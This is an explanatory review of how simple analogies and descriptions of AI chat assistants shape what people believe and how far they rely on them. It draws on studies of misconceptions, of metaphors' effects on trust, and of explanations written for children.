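In *Multiple Analogies for Complex Concepts* (1988; book chapter 1989), Spiro, Feltovich and colleagues argued that simple analogies that help beginners can later keep them from a fuller understanding. One such analogy compares the force-producing parts of a muscle fibre to a crew of rowers. It correctly suggests that many small units pull repeatedly and that their efforts add up, but wrongly suggests that they pull in unison, as rowers do. Spiro and colleagues recommended teaching several analogies, so that each corrects something the others get wrong.

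The team worked with medical students, who must apply concepts to patients, not just recognise them. In a related paper, Spiro, Coulson and colleagues reported widespread, systematic misconceptions among these students about important biomedical concepts. This is weaker evidence against analogies than would come from an experiment that gave some students an analogy and others a literal account. Students may also remember an analogy because it fits a mistake they already make.

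Simple texts can have another drawback. The psychologist Lisa Scharrer and colleagues found that lay people who read an easy text about a scientific claim were more confident in their own judgement of it, and less inclined to consult an expert, than those who read a harder text. Researchers call this the *easiness effect*. If it applies to AI tools, someone who reads that an assistant "guesses the next word" may feel ready to decide whether to use it for a tax return without learning more. Lower confidence isn't always better, though, since a hard text may make people doubt sound judgements.

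### Three simple versions and five questions

The explanation "it guesses the next word" often comes with a comment that changes its meaning. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that the full story is more complex. FOX 13's *This is how chatbots like ChatGPT work* compares chatbots to a phone's text suggestions and says they "essentially just predict the next word". According to PBS's *How Large Language Models Like ChatGPT Work*, the AI has to understand a sentence to guess well. Someone who wants help with a contract might conclude from FOX 13 that a chatbot is too simple for the job, or from PBS that it will understand the contract.

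Two other simple versions are "it looks things up in a huge library" and "it is a keen new assistant". The table compares all three on questions a user might face. It gives the answer a reader could most naturally infer from each version, though some readers would infer something else.

| Question | Correct answer in late 2026 | "It guesses the next word" | "It looks things up in a huge library" | "It is a keen new assistant" |
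|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can it invent a source? | Yes | Yes: right | No: wrong | Probably not: wrong |
| Does it remember last week's chat? | Only if the product saved something and uses it now | No: wrong if memory is on | No: wrong if memory is on | Yes: wrong if memory is off |
| Are its stated reasons its real ones? | Not reliably | No: right to doubt them, but too sweeping | Yes, they come from the books: wrong | Usually: wrong |
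| Can it find today's train fare? | Only if it can search the web | No: wrong if it can search | Yes: wrong if it can't search | Yes, if told to check: wrong if it can't search |
| Does a confident tone mean it is probably right? | Not reliably | No: right | Yes: wrong | Yes: wrong |

The next-word version best explains invented sources, because a program that picks likely words could easily produce a likely title for a book that doesn't exist. The library comparison doesn't account for this error, since a library can lend only real books.

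No single explanation of an AI assistant's memory is correct for every user. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, distinguishes three places where a product can hold information. The model's weights hold a compressed version of its training data and do not change during ordinary use. The model can use the current conversation only while it fits within the amount of text the model can process at once. The product may also keep notes, files or a profile outside the model and add parts of them to later conversations. Whether an assistant remembers last week's conversations depends mostly on this outside storage, so a user has to check the product's settings to find out.

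The question about reasons is harder because the science of how language models reason is far from settled, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). In November 2026, Quanta Magazine reported on researchers who insert "thoughts" into models to study how well the models can detect their own internal states. A reader of the next-word version would be right to doubt an assistant's stated reasons but wrong to think they never matter. Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can affect the answer because it becomes part of the text the model continues from, while a justification written afterwards cannot affect it.

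The comparison with a new assistant fails most clearly on tone. A new colleague who is unsure what to do will often hesitate, but *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier on Security, 2025) points out that language models can sound just as confident when they are obviously wrong as when they are right. It also warns that a model that can explain what makes a product profitable might forget what money is, which a person with that knowledge wouldn't do. The warning dates from January 2025, and newer models are more capable.

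Even when a chatbot expresses doubt, people can misjudge how much. Kejriwal (2026) reports in *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* that chatbots use "likely" for a probability of about 80%, while people take it to mean about 65%. If users assume a chatbot means the same thing by "likely" as a colleague would, they will trust its answer too little.

The new-assistant version is the most useful for the train fare because it suggests telling the assistant to check, which someone who pictures only a word-guesser may never do. The next-word version is a good warning about sources and tone, but its errors about memory and search could stop people from using features they have.

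### Six misconceptions, each partly true

Lin argues that many slogans about language models began as limited comparisons. "A blurry JPEG of the Web", for example, was an analogy with file compression. Such slogans mislead when people repeat them as complete accounts. Lin identifies six misconceptions:

| Misconception | What is true | Mistake that can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Models are just autocomplete | Training starts with predicting the next token | Ignoring what further training and tools add |
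| Models give the average of the internet | They learn which text is likely from a vast amount of it | Thinking that bland answers are inevitable, when settings and instructions contribute |
| Models just memorise their training data | They sometimes reproduce passages from it | Treating every answer as copied text |
| Models remember everything about me, or nothing | The weights stay fixed, but products may store information separately | Expecting a model to learn from every chat, or assuming that a product keeps nothing |
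| Safety training is a removable filter | Some products also have separate filters that developers can remove | Assuming that there is a neutral model underneath |
| Models think like humans, or understand nothing | They can do many tasks without a human-like mind | Taking fluent writing as a sign of feelings, or dismissing real abilities |

The first misconception shows why a true statement about a model can be a poor guide to how well a product performs. Lin cites GeneGPT, a system that lets a language model query genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a genomics test, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44, even though all of them predicted the next token.

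How people use a model also affects how much it helps them. In one trial, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnosis than doctors with conventional resources, although GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher. In a later trial, the doctor and the AI assessed each case separately, and the AI then combined their assessments. Doctors' accuracy rose to 82–85%, from 75% with conventional resources.

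Two of the misconceptions each cover a pair of opposite mistakes, so correcting one mistake can encourage the other. For example, telling a user "it doesn't remember you" would correct the belief that an assistant learns from everything they type, but might also lead them to type in a secret that the company then keeps in its records. Lin's paper classifies misconceptions but doesn't survey users, so it can't show how many people hold each one or whether these corrections help.

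### Picturing an assistant as a search engine

In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) observed people using something close to the library version. Twenty students used Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's Edge browser, to research a cooking ingredient and plan a day out. They talked through what they were doing, and the researchers asked them how they thought Copilot worked.

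Participants most often pictured Copilot as a search engine that summarises what it finds. This was roughly correct, since Copilot based its answers on results from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. It also led some participants to wonder, sensibly, whether companies had paid for Copilot's links, as they do for prominence in search results.

The picture did not help participants judge whether a source supported a statement. They knew that chatbots can make things up, but in most cases just seeing citations reassured them enough that they didn't check further. One student asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme and thought a linked site looked reliable because of its address. When the interviewer asked what the site was about, the student found that it offered training in how to talk to people in distress and that "thyme" was part of a memory aid.

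Participants also commonly believed that Copilot would give the same answer to the same question later if its sources hadn't changed. That would be reasonable for a library catalogue, but sampling can change a model's answer.

The students may have got their idea of how Copilot works from the product and the study itself. Copilot displayed messages such as "searching for vegetarian restaurants near Soho", and the interviewer had begun by using it to look up the weather. The study was also small, all the students came from one university, and Copilot was then running on GPT-4, so the results don't show how often users of current assistants make these mistakes.

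### Machine, tool or companion

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether descriptions of language models change what people believe about them. They randomly assigned 470 Americans with little knowledge of AI to watch one of three videos, each under five minutes long, or no video. One presented language models as machines and explained next-word prediction and sampling. Another presented them as tools and gave tips for using them. The third presented them as companions and compared talking to one with talking to a close friend.

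Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as holding beliefs or getting tired. People who had watched the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. They also gave higher ratings to capacities the video hadn't mentioned. They had learned that a model is like a friend and inferred further similarities themselves, as people do with metaphors. However, they were no more likely than others to think a model has bodily capacities.

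Together, the three videos raised people's average confidence in their ratings from 4.47 to 4.95, although the videos gave very different accounts of what a model is.

Participants who watched the machine video also took a short comprehension test, with questions such as how models usually choose the next word. The video contained all the answers, so the test could show whether people had followed it, but not whether they could predict what an assistant would do when asked for today's train fare.

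In August 2025, Chen and colleagues tested whether the videos changed behavior. In the study, 604 people answered eight factual questions with help from Theta, the invented assistant from the experiment by Kim and colleagues. Their answers matched Theta's between 74% and 77% of the time, regardless of which video they had watched, if any. The companion video again changed beliefs about models but had no clear effect on reliance.

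Half of Theta's explanations contradicted themselves. The machine video's one effect was to widen the gap between how often people agreed with consistent responses and how often they agreed with contradictory ones. Across all groups, people agreed with 85% of the consistent responses and 62% of the contradictory ones, compared with 87% and 57% among those who had watched the machine video. These viewers may have been more alert to contradictions, but half of the contradictory explanations came with a right answer, so agreeing with fewer of them wasn't necessarily better judgement.

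### How far a short description moves people

An older experiment found that a metaphor can strongly affect how much people like a tool. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) asked 260 people to plan a trip from Montreal with what they thought was an AI. A hidden person actually wrote the replies, without knowing which metaphor the participant had seen. Participants found the supposed AI easier to use, and were more willing to adopt it and cooperate with it, when the metaphor suggested low competence, such as a toddler, than when it suggested high competence, such as a shrewd executive.

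Khadpe and colleagues explain this by saying that people judge a tool against what they expected. A tool described as a "toddler" is impressive if it can compare travel packages, while one described as an "executive" is not. But in another of their studies, metaphors that suggested high competence made people more eager to try the system. A company that uses such a metaphor may therefore gain users and then disappoint them.

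The toddler metaphor did well even though it described the system's abilities very inaccurately. But the experiment predates modern chat assistants, and people who use one every day may be harder to influence with a single phrase.

Other descriptions barely affect trust. In a University of Siena experiment reported in *The Influence of Framing, Domain and Task Type on Trust in AI*, Guidi, Reina and colleagues (2025) gave 280 Italians one of three texts: a history of AI, an account of its technical features and abilities, or a recipe for tiramisu. Participants then rated six imaginary AI systems. Neither text about AI produced reliably more or less trust than the recipe. Trust depended more on what the systems were for, and was highest in insurance, lower in medicine and lowest in personal relationships.

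These texts described AI in general, without a metaphor, and participants never used the systems they rated. Chu, Karcz and colleagues (2025), in *User Judgment of an AI Model is Biased by its Description*, instead described the particular system people were about to use. Forty-two students did a practice job interview and later received feedback supposedly from an AI, though researchers had scored the interviews by hand. Half of the students read that a graduate student had built a "basic" model from 150 interview transcripts. The others read that Meta had built an "advanced" one, trained on 63 million news articles and more than 100 transcripts.

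Students who read about the advanced model agreed more with the feedback and more often changed their ratings of their own answers to match the system's (p = 0.004). They were also more willing to apply the advice. Yet their trust ratings did not differ significantly from the other group's (p = 0.269). With only 21 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference in trust. Still, it suggests that a description can change how much people rely on a system even when their trust ratings do not differ significantly.

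A short description seems to have most influence on the matters it covers. The description of Meta's model gave the students a reason to expect better advice, because who built a model and how much data they used are real, if weak, evidence of its quality. A history of AI gives no such reason to trust an imaginary insurance system, which may be why Guidi and colleagues found so little effect. Chen and colleagues' companion video discussed minds without covering factual answers, and it changed beliefs about minds more than the use of those answers.

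### Writing for young readers

Published explanations for children are often longer and harder than the phrase "third-grader version" suggests. *These 5 quirks reveal how AI doesn't think like we do* (Hulick, 2026), written for the young readers of Science News Explores, takes 12 minutes to read, and the magazine gives it a readability score of 6.7. If that score refers to a US school grade, as such scores usually do, the article suits children of about 11 or 12, rather than third-graders, who are eight or nine.

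The title and one-line summary keep one important fact, that AI learns and reasons differently from people, and connect it with strange behavior. This avoids the main error of the new-assistant version. But the title and summary leave out how a model produces text, so a child who read only those lines would expect surprises but wouldn't know which ones.

An older Science News Explores article, *Here's why AI like ChatGPT probably won't reach humanlike understanding*, includes a puzzle. If ABCD becomes ABCE, what should IJKL become? Most people and most language models answer IJKM. The article then asks readers to imagine the same puzzle with a jumbled alphabet, to illustrate the idea that models are worse than people at adapting a skill to a new situation.

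The puzzle illustrates the link between a model's training and what it can do, and leaves out tokens and sampling. It is better than just saying that AI "doesn't really think" because a child can try it. But the article dates from 2025 or earlier, and models have improved greatly since. Someone who remembers the puzzle as proof of a permanent limit of AI may now have the kind of misconception Spiro and colleagues warned about.

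### When a simple version is safe

A simple version can contain errors and still be safe to use, as philosophers who defend idealisation argue. For an AI tool, the evidence suggests four conditions:

- The errors don't affect any decision the reader is likely to make.
- The reader learns where the comparison stops, in words as plain as the comparison itself.
- The explanation covers features of the product, such as search and memory, as well as the model.
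- Someone has checked what readers conclude from it.

By the first condition, "it guesses the next word" is safe for someone who wants a birthday poem, because train fares and last week's chats don't matter to them, but it is unsafe for someone buying a ticket. "It is a keen new assistant" works for drafting an email, where the user should give clear instructions and read the result before sending it, but fails when the user has to judge a medical answer by how sure it sounds. "It looks things up in a huge library" is unsafe for anyone who plans to rely on a source without opening it.

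None of the three meets the second or third condition as it stands. A longer version for a child could be:

"It writes by guessing the next word, again and again. It can make things up, even the name of a book, and still sound sure. It can look things up or use notes from old chats only if those parts are turned on. If you ask why it said something, the reason it gives may not be the real one."

This is about 60 words long and gives the right answer to all five questions, provided the child can see whether search and memory are on. But the added sentences are mostly separate facts to remember, so they won't help much with other questions. Children can work out further answers from the library and new assistant comparisons, though many of those answers will be wrong.

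It is not known whether the longer version meets the fourth condition. None of these experiments gave people a metaphor for a current chat assistant and then asked them to predict what it would do, and none tested children aged eight or nine. Chen and colleagues measured the effects of their videos within minutes, while Spiro and colleagues were concerned with misconceptions that last for years. Researchers testing the 60-word version would have to question children again after several weeks, because the children might remember the word-guesser and forget the warnings.
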